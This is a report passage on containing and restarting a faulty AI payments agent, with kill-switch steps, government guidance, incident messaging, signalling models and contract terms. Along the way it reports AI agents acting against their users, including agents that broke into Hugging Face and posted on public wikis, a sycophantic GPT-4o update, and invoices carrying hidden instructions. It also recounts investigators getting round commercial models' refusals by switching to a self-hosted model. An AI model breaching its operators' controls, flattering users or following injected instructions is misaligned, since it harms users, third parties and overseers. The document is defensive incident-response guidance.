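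The agent may also have scheduled a payment for Friday, or asked another program to change a supplier's account number. If the bank stops the agent midway through a task, the agent may have sent a payment without marking the invoice as paid, and the staff who take over could pay the supplier again.

The NCSC addressed part of this problem in interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several agents had acted in ways their operators had not intended. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes its recommendation that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Ending the agent's own process may not be enough. Operators also need controls that quickly restrict its network access, so that it cannot reach the payment system, and cut its connection to the model, which supplies its decisions.

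The NCSC also counts an agent's credentials and open sessions as part of its "blast radius", meaning everything it could damage, and recommends short-lived credentials where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In some systems, an agent keeps the access it has already obtained until that access expires, even if the bank revokes the credential behind it. If access expires after ten minutes, the agent can keep it for at most ten minutes after the bank revokes the credential.

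The bank could stop its agent in this order:

1. Hold every outgoing payment the agent has approved, including scheduled ones.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials and end its open sessions.
3. Cut its connection to the model and stop its software.
4. List the agent's instructions since it was last known to be working properly, and find out which have gone through.
5. Cancel the rest, ask for misdirected money back and correct any altered supplier records.

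Holding payments comes first because it is the only step that stops money already on its way out. It is also brief enough that either company would let the other impose it. A developer acting alone can only stop the model from responding, so the agreement should require the bank's software to hold the payment queue automatically when that happens.

The fourth step depends on records that many organisations don't keep. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* recommends logging an agent's prompts, tools, actions, permissions and settings, as well as where its outputs went and what they triggered.

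### Shutdown policies and evidence

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for "SI control incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's controls. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, according to National Law Review.

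The Vanguard USA says operators should have a shutdown policy for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitoring that fails or is tampered with. The bank could easily overlook a monitoring failure, because a missing log contains no suspicious payments, so its agreement should treat the loss of the agent's log as a trigger in itself. The agencies also recommend automatically shutting down the affected run of an agent and pausing similar agents. If the bank had a refund agent that used the same model, it would pause that agent too.

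Operators should then preserve the model weights, operating environment and logs that the investigation needs, including logs of actions that a control blocked. In the example, the developer would keep the faulty version of the model, and the bank would keep its own instructions, settings and payment records. A rollback or rebuild can overwrite this evidence, so the companies should make copies first. They can hold payments immediately, because a hold doesn't destroy evidence. The investigation could also outlast a 30-day retention period, so any trigger should suspend routine deletion at both companies.

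The agencies wrote the practices mainly for training and evaluation, which makes them less useful to the bank. The practices also exclude actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, so a payment triggered by text a fraudster hid in an invoice would not count as a control incident. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar adds that the recommended monitoring omits the identities and access tokens a deployed agent uses. The bank can adopt the shutdown and restart steps, but it should apply them to attacks as well as malfunctions and also monitor its agent's credentials.

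### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 gives some idea of how long a rollback takes. On Friday 25 April, the company released a version of GPT-4o that turned out to be overly agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what followed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The company watched early use for two days and concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The rollback ended about four days after the release.

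OpenAI controlled the model, the servers and the application, and needed nobody's permission. A developer with outside customers would probably take longer. At $200,000 an hour, the bank's $2m would be gone well before a 24-hour rollback finished. Rollback therefore suits recovery better than containment. The bank should hold payments first, then let the developer restore the older model while staff do the work.

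The bank's restart conditions should also give weight to the judgement of the staff who check the agent's work, since a standard test may not cover the fault that caused the incident. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests and user trials had looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for excessive agreeableness, and it released the update anyway. It later said it would let concerns like the testers' block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

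### How a fallback changes the decision to stop

Every kind of fallback has weaknesses. An older model may share the fault, ordinary software may handle only simple invoices, and staff are slow. O'Brien and colleagues add that in some areas it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback. In May 2026, the NCSC and its counterparts in four other countries advised organisations adopting agents to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency (Doyle, 2026, *NCSC warns organisations not to rush into agentic AI*).

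In the illustrative case, holding payments costs the bank $10,000 an hour, so its $200,000 stop would last 20 working hours. Suppose the bank trains staff who can approve the same payments by hand at an extra cost of $2,000 an hour. The 20-hour stop would then cost $40,000, and the bank's action threshold would fall from 10% to 2% ($40,000 / $2m).

That removes much of the disagreement between the companies without either having to reveal its evidence or change its estimate. The bank's estimates of 4% after the weaker alarm and 3.3% after a lone warning were too low to justify a $200,000 stop, but they easily justify a $40,000 one. The bank would also now prefer to let either company order a full stop, at an expected cost of $5,045, rather than require both to agree, at an expected cost of $7,555.

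The trained staff save the bank more in a long outage. The withdrawal of Fable 5 covered 12 full working days, or 96 working hours. An outage of that length would cost the bank $192,000 with the trained staff and $960,000 without them. These savings depend on the staff keeping up with the work and making few expensive mistakes. They may not manage that on payday, so the bank should calculate a separate threshold for its busiest days.

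### Agreeing on restart conditions

*Restart conditions* set out what must be shown, and to whom, before the service resumes. Under the October practices, operators should rebuild the system from verified copies and fix or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited. They should check that the monitoring, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls work. They should also check, for instance by replaying the incident, that the strengthened controls would have caught it. Someone then records the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

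The bank could replay the forged invoices that its agent approved, but the test should also include new forgeries that the developer hasn't seen. Otherwise, the developer could train the model to reject those particular invoices without fixing the underlying fault.

The companies may still disagree about the results. Suppose the alarm with the 5% false-alarm rate has stopped the agent. The companies then run a test that a sound agent passes 95% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time. Each company will restart the agent once its estimate of the probability that the agent is faulty is below its original action threshold.

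| Illustrative figures | Bank | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to restart below | 10% | 6% |
| After the alarm | 15%: stay stopped | 49%: stay stopped |
| After the agent passes one test | 3.7%: restart | 17%: stay stopped |
| After it passes two independent tests | 0.8%: restart | 4%: restart |

After one test, the bank would want to resume payments while the developer would refuse. They can avoid this dispute by requiring two tests in the agreement. The tests must be independent, because a second set of similar invoices could miss the same fault. With the cheaper fallback and a 2% threshold, the bank will also want the second test. A cheaper fallback therefore makes the bank willing to stop the agent sooner and wait longer before restarting it.

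Each company can certify only what it controls. The developer can confirm which version is running and what it repaired, and the bank can confirm that it has corrected its supplier records, issued new credentials and restored its payment limits. If the developer will not show the bank its internal tests, an outside auditor could examine them and report only whether the model met the agreed conditions.

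O'Brien and colleagues point to the COVID-19 vaccine trials as a possible model. When a participant fell ill, the trial's investigator told the company, which told the regulator and an independent safety board. If the board or the company was concerned, the trial paused. The board then investigated and recommended restarting, restarting slowly with more testing, or staying stopped. Regulators reviewed its advice. This kept the company from deciding alone, but it could be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. The bank and the developer could name one independent reviewer in advance and give them 48 hours to answer.

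### Returning in stages

After an incident, the agent can regain its powers gradually, much as customers regained access to Anthropic's suspended models in stages.

If the bank let the agent handle a tenth of its former payments, the possible loss would fall to about a tenth, but so would the benefit, and the balance between them would stay much the same. A staged return helps mainly by producing evidence before the agent can do much harm. The bank should therefore begin by letting the agent recommend payments while staff make every decision.

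| Stage (illustrative) | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At least two days | Recommend payments for staff to decide | 300 recommendations in a row without a serious error; no more than two approvals among 100 new forged invoices | Bank for the results, developer for the repair |
| 2. At least three days | Pay established suppliers up to $5,000 | No misdirected payments; a successful test of the payment hold | Bank, with the developer confirming no new cases at other customers |
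| 3. At least two weeks | Work within its normal limits, with extra checks by staff | No trigger has gone off | Both |

The figure of 300 comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is probably below 3 / *n*, with 95% confidence. A clean run of 300 therefore suggests a rate below 1%. It is weak evidence of how the agent handles rare events such as forged invoices, so the first stage tests those separately. Staff must also judge each invoice for themselves, because if they approve whatever the agent recommends, the first stage will expose the bank to the same losses as full service.

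### When only one company is satisfied

If the developer is satisfied but the bank is not, the agent stays off. The case is harder when the developer blocks a restart the bank wants. The developer may have seen problems elsewhere that it cannot disclose, or it may be worried about its reputation and have little reason to care how long the bank waits.

The developer should have to identify an agreed condition that the agent has not met. General unease should not be enough once the time limit has expired. During the dispute, the agent can work at stage 1 if the developer is willing to let it make recommendations. Otherwise, the bank stays on its fallback. The reviewer then decides whether the agent has met the conditions, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe and one the reviewer is more likely to be able to answer in 48 hours.

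If the reviewer finds that the agent has met the conditions, the developer should restore the bank's access unless a legal order forbids it or the developer considers the model so dangerous that it withdraws that version from every customer using it for payments. The second exception is needed because no contract should force a company to supply a model it believes will cause serious harm. Requiring the developer to withdraw the version from all these customers makes the exception harder to misuse, since the developer could not keep one bank offline to gain an advantage in a dispute over fees.

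This rule could also deter a developer from acting on a real danger that affects only one bank's unusual set-up. The developer could instead offer that bank an earlier version or a narrower set of tools, and leave compensation for the lost time to the contract. If the companies still disagree when the fallback's 21-day limit expires, the bank's senior managers should decide whether to extend it or move to another supplier. A new supplier's model should go through the same three stages, since it has no record of handling the bank's invoices.

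## Sharing information and acting together during the incident

If the bank stops its agent without telling the developer, the developer may spend the next hour investigating what looks like a network failure, or roll back a model that can no longer make payments. To avoid this, the companies have to exchange a few facts quickly, but they can keep their risk assessments private.

### The minimum message

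A first message should cover the trigger observed, the time, the affected version, the action taken, the action requested and when the next update will come. No published standard appears to define such a message between a developer and a deployer. In the illustrative case, the bank might send this one:

| Field | Bank's message to the developer |
|---|---|
| Trigger observed | The agent approved three payments in an hour to accounts missing from the verified supplier list. |
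| Time | Third approval at 09:50 UTC, Tuesday. |
| Affected version | Your model, version 4.2, with our instructions, version 17. |
| Action taken | We held all outgoing payments at 09:52 and revoked the agent's credentials at 09:55. Staff are approving payments. |
| Action requested | Keep all logs for our account from Monday 00:00 UTC. Leave our model version unchanged. Tell us by 10:30 whether other customers on 4.2 have reported misdirected payments. |
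| Next update | 11:00 UTC, from the duty officer. |

The message gives two version numbers because a change by either company could have caused the fault. It separates what the bank has done from what it wants, so the developer knows it doesn't have to cut off the agent. Setting a time for the next update spares the people doing the work from constant calls. The bank should send that update even if it has nothing new to report, because the developer can't tell whether silence means all is well or the duty officer has lost their connection.

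The bank can also attach the identifiers of the three requests, so that the developer can find those requests in its own records without the bank sending any invoices. CoSAI recommends logging an identifier for each session so that investigators can follow one event through several systems. If a cloud company hosts the model, the bank should send the host the same message, since the host may hold the records of the requests.

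The message leaves out the cause, the likely loss and the probability of a fault. In a brief published in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum warned that reporting deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that the root cause is already known. The Forum was writing about reports to authorities, but a company that has known about a problem for ten minutes is even less likely to know the cause. CoSAI also recommends approving message templates beforehand, so that lawyers don't have to check the wording during the incident.

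### Why the other company may doubt a warning

The developer can check most of the bank's message against its own logs. The bank would find it harder to judge a phone call in which the developer said it was seriously worried about the model but could not explain why. The developer doesn't pay the $200,000 that stopping would cost the bank, so it may exaggerate the danger. In another incident, the developer might play down a fault to avoid losing customers, and the bank might do the same to keep its agent running.

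Crawford and Sobel modelled this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the true value, because the receiver would not believe anything more precise.

For example, suppose a fault's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The bank wants its response to match the severity, while the developer wants the bank's response to be 10 points stronger. Each company's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants. If the bank took the developer's exact figures at face value, the developer would report a fault of 40 as 50. The bank would expect this and discount the figure, which would give the developer a reason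 to inflate it further.

Two classes of warning would work better. The developer calls a fault "minor" if its severity is below 30 and "serious" otherwise, and the bank responds at the middle of the range, which is 15 for a minor fault and 65 for a serious one. For a fault of severity 20, the developer wants a response of 30. That is closer to 15 than to 65, so the developer has no reason to exaggerate. At a severity of 30, it wants a response of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so the classes have to divide there.

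The more closely the companies' interests match, the more classes they can use. If the developer wanted a response only 5 points stronger, three classes would work, and if the gap were 1 point, seven would. With a gap of 25 points or more, the bank would learn nothing from a bare warning. The bank and the developer should agree on two or three classes of warning, each with its own response, and not expect to trust each other's percentages.

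In the model, lying carries no penalty and the receiver knows how far the sender's interests differ from its own. In practice, a developer that raises false alarms may lose the bank's trust for years, and that risk makes its warnings more credible than the model predicts. But the bank may not know whether the developer is exaggerating the danger or understating it, which makes the warnings less credible.

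### Evidence, reviewers and cryptography

The companies could make a private assessment more credible in three ways:

| Method | What the other company sees | Exposes exaggeration? | Use in AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share raw evidence | The evidence | Yes, if it can check the evidence | In use |
| Trusted third party | Only the third party's conclusion | Yes, if the third party examines the evidence | In use for reviews, but apparently not for decisions during an incident |
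| Cryptographic comparison | Only which number is higher | No | None known |

Raw evidence, such as test results, is the most direct kind of information the developer can share. If the developer shares none, the bank can't conclude too much, because the developer may be protecting another customer's data. The bank would have reason to suspect the worst if the developer could easily have shared reassuring results.

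A third party could examine both companies' evidence and tell them only whether to stop the agent. AI developers already give outsiders confidential material for other purposes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a report in May 2026. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR says a full investigation of one serious incident could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A reviewer answering within an hour would need a much simpler question, such as whether three customers have reported the same fault.

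The reviewer must see the evidence as well as the estimates. After the weaker alarm in the earlier example, the bank put the chance of a fault at 4% and the developer put it at 19%. Suppose they had agreed to stop the agent if the average was above 10%. The average is about 12%, so they should stop it. But the bank could keep the agent running by claiming 0%, which would bring the average just below 10%. The developer could respond by inflating its estimate.

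Two parties can use cryptography to compare numbers without revealing them to anyone. In 1982, the computer scientist Andrew Yao described the problem using two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. One solution works like a row of locked boxes. Suppose the developer and the bank each rate the danger from 1 to 10, and the developer's rating is 7. The developer prepares ten numbered boxes and puts "yes" in boxes 1 to 6, meaning that its rating is higher than the number on the box, and "no" in the rest. The bank, whose rating is 3, opens box 3 and finds "yes". It learns that the developer is more worried, but not by how much. A technique called oblivious transfer ensures that the bank can open only one box and that the developer can't tell which.

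Danish farmers used related cryptography in 2008 to trade sugar-beet contracts without revealing their bids, so the mathematics is practical. But it would do little for the bank and the developer, because it keeps their numbers secret without stopping either of them from entering a false one. Repeated comparisons would also weaken the secrecy, since the bank could halve the possible range each time and work out the developer's estimate to the nearest percentage point in seven comparisons.

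For most triggers, a few pieces of raw evidence should be enough. The companies can bring in the third party only for disputes they can't settle with a log entry.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face coordinated

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face was a third party, not a deployer of the models involved, but the two companies still had to work out together what had happened, as a developer and a deployer would.

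Hugging Face contained the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model the system used. By then, Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

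According to OpenAI's technical report, the companies first made contact the next day, when OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. OpenAI stopped the tests involved but did not yet connect them with the breach.

The companies found the connection by matching evidence. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company could check the details against its own records instead of relying on the other's opinion. Finding the connection might have taken longer if OpenAI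 had deleted the files during its clean-up without copying them first.

This discovery came four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Exchanging account and server names on 17 July might have shortened the delay, if Hugging Face had found them by then. But OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, so neither company had an obvious reason to compare such details. The companies announced the connection on 21 July, and OpenAI (2026) said that they were investigating together.

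#### When safeguards blocked the investigators

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried models behind commercial APIs, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked requests containing real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no stolen credentials or attack data left its systems.

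The episode added to a dispute over downloadable models. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf argued that defenders need wide access to tools nearly as capable as the best "within hours or even minutes", according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected the idea that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves.

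### Five measures to prepare together

The bank and the developer can prepare a contact channel, access to logs, public statements, warnings to other customers and emergency access to capable models.

The contact channel must not depend on the affected systems. The bank's agent may be able to read the inbox that receives invoices, so staff should not use that inbox to discuss how to stop the agent. The duty officer's phone line is safer, but it needs a backup number. A fraudster could also pose as the developer and ask the bank to release its held payments, so each company should call back on the number in the agreement before acting on an unexpected request. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

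The logs that both companies preserve after a trigger should include the model's raw outputs, which CoSAI advises keeping because the same prompt may produce a different answer the next time. The agreement should also specify who may see the logs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, resorted to publicly asking OpenAI for the agent's complete records so that independent researchers could study them (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI replied that its review was continuing. It published its technical report a month later, on the same day as a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

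OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates covered many of the key events before the breach, but not the days when OpenAI and Hugging Face made contact and identified the source. An agreement can set the period to be examined in advance so that one company doesn't choose it. For example, the period could run from the last time the agent was known to be working properly until payments resume. The bank could give the developer the records of the disputed payments within a few hours, and let an independent investigator see the rest.

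Before making a public statement, each company should show the other its draft and allow an hour or two for factual corrections. Neither should have a veto, because a legal deadline may arrive before they agree. Both companies should also check what they write about anyone else. Hugging Face had to amend its account of the breach to make clear that the agents had not compromised the infrastructure of Modal, a cloud company. The agents had entered through software that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured.

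An accurate joint statement can still draw criticism for how it presents responsibility. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel objects that the companies' account seemed to blame the model rather than the people who ran the experiment. The bank and the developer could avoid this criticism by describing what the agent did, which controls failed and who operated them, and waiting until after the investigation to address fault.

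The developer should warn other customers on the affected version without waiting for a complete explanation. It can use the same six fields and leave out the bank's name and any details that would help an attacker. By 25 September, OpenAI had similarly notified dozens of third-party organisations about harmful or unexpected activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. It sent the notices as its review progressed and generally withheld the recipients' names.

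How a developer classifies an event can delay such warnings. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI put the Hugging Face breach through its normal incident process, but treated its agents' posts on public wikis as another example of behaviour it had already described in research. People whose wikis were affected have to clean them up however OpenAI classifies the posts, so the agreement should base the duty to warn on how an event affects the recipient. OpenAI's technical report promises clearer rules on who decides to pause a system, notify those affected and return the system to use.

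Emergency access to models needs to be approved before an incident. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security teams access to its models' cyber capabilities, but OpenAI added Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had contained the attack. The developer could approve two or three named investigators at the bank in advance, and let them try the model on an old forged invoice with hidden instructions. The bank should also keep a model from another supplier on its own servers. The developer's model might miss the same forgeries that fooled the agent, and using it would send the evidence to a company that may be partly at fault.

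### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

AI developers already have one formal arrangement for exchanging warnings. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. The Forum's brief lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The agreement covers information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, including the people and methods behind attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed safety or security purposes, one of which is preparing for incidents by working out countermeasures in advance. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at its members, but the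 brief gives no examples or figures.

The bank cannot take part in the agreement because it isn't a member of the Forum. The Forum plans to include other developers of advanced models and is exploring how to share information with governments, but its brief mentions no plans to include deployers. The agreement would probably cover a new way of hiding instructions in invoices, but might not cover a model that misreads invoices. Amazon and Microsoft also host models for other companies, so either could learn of a weakness through the Forum before its customers do. The bank therefore needs its own right to a warning.

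It could still adopt the limits on how shared information is used. For instance, the bank could let the developer use its payment records to investigate and repair the fault but not to train other products. The Forum also cautions that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. The bank and the developer can't remove this risk by contract, since the bank's call may start the developer's legal deadline for reporting. But they can make the first message compulsory, so that neither has to decide whether to send it.

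### Playbooks that software can read

Some of these steps could run automatically. CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is a format for writing security procedures that software can read and carry out. It comes from OASIS, the standards body that hosts CoSAI, and CoSAI's incident framework includes a section on it. A CACAO playbook can contain actions, parallel steps and conditional branches.

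For the payments agent, a playbook might work as follows:

1. When the agent approves a third payment to an unknown account within an hour, the bank's software holds those payments.
2. It fills in the trigger, time and version from the logs, sends the message to the developer and calls the bank's duty officer.
3. If the duty officer has recorded no decision after 15 minutes, it asks the developer to pause the bank's access.

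CACAO also supports digital signatures, so each company can check that nobody has altered the agreed steps. But the companies still have to decide how much evidence justifies a stop, and no developer and deployer appear to have published a joint CACAO playbook.

The two companies' automated systems could also react to each other. For example, the developer's software might mistake the agent's sudden silence for a fault in the model and restore an older version. The rule that only the lead company changes the model or its configuration should therefore apply to software too, and a person at that company should approve each change.

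## Contract terms and payments that make both sides keep to the plan

The bank and the developer can agree on a sensible plan and still abandon it during an incident. Stopping the agent costs the bank money that day. The harm that a stop would prevent may never happen, and some of it would fall on suppliers, employees or the developer's other customers. The manager who orders the stop will also have to justify the lost money, and can rarely prove that the stop prevented anything.

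### Why companies break promises they meant to keep

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described this problem as *time inconsistency*. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce but not the best to follow when the time comes. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for dams there, but once the houses exist, it will prefer to protect them. People expect this, so unless a law stops them, they build the houses and the government pays for the dams.

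The developer might let the bank's agent make large payments only because the bank has promised to stop it whenever the weaker alarm goes off. But once the agent can make those payments, the bank has what it wanted. If the alarm then goes off, the bank would rather carry on, because its estimate of the risk is still below its threshold. A developer that foresees this won't allow large payments. The developer may also promise prompt warnings to win the contract, then hesitate to give one that would reveal that its newest model misreads invoices.

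A promise that nobody can break is also dangerous, because the companies cannot foresee every case. For example, the alarm might go off an hour before the bank pays a client's whole workforce. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) studies the same dilemma for central banks. In her model, the government does best if it can overrule the central bank only at a cost, so that it overrules the bank only in extreme circumstances. The bank and the developer could likewise let a named senior manager refuse a stop at a price set in the contract.

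### What the standard terms allow

Any incident plan has to fit the contract the bank signs for the model. The published terms of five large suppliers give the suppliers broad rights to suspend a customer and give the customer little in return.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, let the company suspend access if it reasonably believes that its services face a risk or an attack, or that a customer has broken its rules. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 allows suspension in a "Security Emergency", which includes use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm to a third party. AWS (2026) can suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to others or could expose them to liability. Google Cloud's terms, in a copy from April 2026, mainly allow suspension for breaches of its policies and to protect its services and other customers. Microsoft's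 online subscription agreement of March 2019 mainly allows suspension for unauthorised access to data, unpaid bills and broken rules.

| Supplier | Notice | Extent and end of a suspension | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | Any or all services, until soon after someone fixes the cause | Nothing; Anthropic accepts no liability for suspensions |
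| OpenAI | Reasonable efforts to warn first, but it may act without notice | Reasonable efforts to keep it narrow and restore access promptly | No set payment |
| Google Cloud | 24 hours to correct a policy breach; none in urgent cases | All or part of the service, until the problem ends | No set payment; no claim for lost profits |
| Microsoft | Advance notice unless the need is immediate | The minimum necessary part, while the reason lasts | No claim for business interruption |
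| AWS | At the time of suspension | Any or all services; AWS may end the contract if the cause remains after 30 days | No service credits, and AWS may still charge fees |

Most of these grounds assume that the customer has done something wrong or that someone is attacking the service. A bank whose agent misreads invoices has broken no rule. OpenAI's and AWS's wording would probably cover this case because the errors could harm suppliers, but Anthropic's and Microsoft's covers it less clearly. The incident agreement should therefore make any agreed trigger a ground for suspension.

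All five suppliers generally cap their liability at about 12 months of fees. If the bank paid $300,000 a year and a fault cost it $2m, it could recover at most $300,000, and probably less, because the terms also exclude indirect losses. The caps protect customers too, so if the bank ignored a trigger and the developer lost $10m, the developer could also recover at most $300,000. Neither company would lose much in a lawsuit, so the threat of one won't keep them to the plan. OpenAI's cap has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which might apply to a company that deliberately ignored an agreed trigger.

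None of the five main agreements includes a general duty to help a customer investigate a faulty model. Anthropic's customers must answer its reasonable requests for information about how they use the service, but Anthropic makes no matching promise. OpenAI promises to cooperate in restoring access. Google provides technical support to customers who pay for it and leaves them responsible for their own applications. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that an investigation may depend on a contractual right to the vendor's records and cooperation. EU banks have some leverage because DORA requires their technology contracts to include help with incidents.

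A suspension can also disable more than the agent. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* explain that when Google suspends a project, the software running in it shuts down and users lose access. If the bank runs the agent in the same project as the software that holds suspicious payments, it could lose that safeguard too. The bank should keep them in separate accounts, preferably with different suppliers.

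### What a customer can negotiate

Large customers can negotiate changes to the standard terms. OpenAI's order form takes precedence over its general agreement, and Anthropic's terms allow amendments that both parties sign. But Linklaters' *What should my contract say about AI* cautions that terms that look robust in a template may be very hard to negotiate with large technology companies.

*Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that more deals include performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and a duty to put things right when outputs fall short. *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), from the contract software company ThoughtRiver, says incident response clauses are "becoming standard", but accuracy warranties and liability for a model's false statements are still in dispute.

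The closest published models for a joint plan come from governments. In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, released a draft contract clause. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required suppliers to report a confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours, send daily updates until they resolved it and keep relevant logs for at least 90 days. The government could have suspended its use of a system until the supplier fixed performance problems. The draft took its definition of an incident from a federal information security law, so it might not have covered a model that misread a document. It also didn't set shared triggers for the two sides.

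Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a substantially revised clause in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new version applies only when a contract involves government data, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) explains. GSA took comments on it until 3 August.

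Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has published model clauses for government buyers. Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses Provide Framework for AI Procurement* describes them as a useful guide for private companies too. Under the clauses, a seller that helps an agency develop an AI tool must tell the agency if people or property are harmed. But the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) points out that the clauses do not recognise the buyer's own role in using AI safely. In the example, they would require the developer to warn the bank but would not require the bank to stop its agent.

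The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic demands can prolong or wreck negotiations. The developer will probably agree most readily to requests it can easily meet, such as a duty officer's number, preserved logs and notice of a suspension. It is much less likely to give the bank a veto over suspensions or accept unlimited liability. The likelihood that it will agree to a payment for each stop is somewhere in between, because it may have its own reasons to offer one.

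### Paying the bank to stop

In the illustrative case, a stop costs the bank $200,000 and the developer $600,000. If the developer pays the bank an amount *t* for each stop, the payment lowers the bank's cost and raises its own. Their action thresholds become:

Bank: ($200,000 − *t*) / $2m

Developer: ($600,000 + *t*) / $10m

A payment of $66,667 makes both thresholds 6.7%. A single company that owned both businesses would use the same threshold, because stopping would cost it $800,000 in total and a fault would cost $12m.

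Even with equal thresholds, the companies can make different decisions because they still disagree about the risk. After the weaker alarm, which goes off 20% of the time when there is no fault, the bank puts the chance of a fault at 4.3% and the developer at 19%. The bank expects to lose about $87,000 if it doesn't stop, and stopping would cost it $200,000, so it needs a payment of at least $113,000. The developer expects to lose about $1.91m, so it could pay the bank up to $1.31m after covering its own cost of stopping. Any payment between those amounts makes both companies willing to stop.

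| Payment per stop (illustrative) | Bank's threshold | Developer's threshold | Who would stop after the weaker alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | Developer |
| $66,667 | 6.7% | 6.7% | Developer |
| $120,000 | 4% | 7.2% | Both |
| $150,000 | 2.5% | 7.5% | Both |
| $1.4m | Below zero | 20% | Bank |

If the developer pays the bank $150,000 each time it stops for an alarm, both companies expect to do better than if they ignored the alarm. The developer expects the alarm to go off 23.5% of the time, so it expects to pay about $35,000 for stops it expects to be worth $309,000. The bank would expect to lose about $23,000 by stopping at every alarm without the payment, but to gain about $8,000 with it.

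Much of the workable range for the payment is too high. If the bank received more than $200,000, it would profit from every stop, even when nothing was wrong with the agent, and could be tempted to set off the alarm itself. The payment should be less than the stop costs the bank and should be due only after an agreed trigger.

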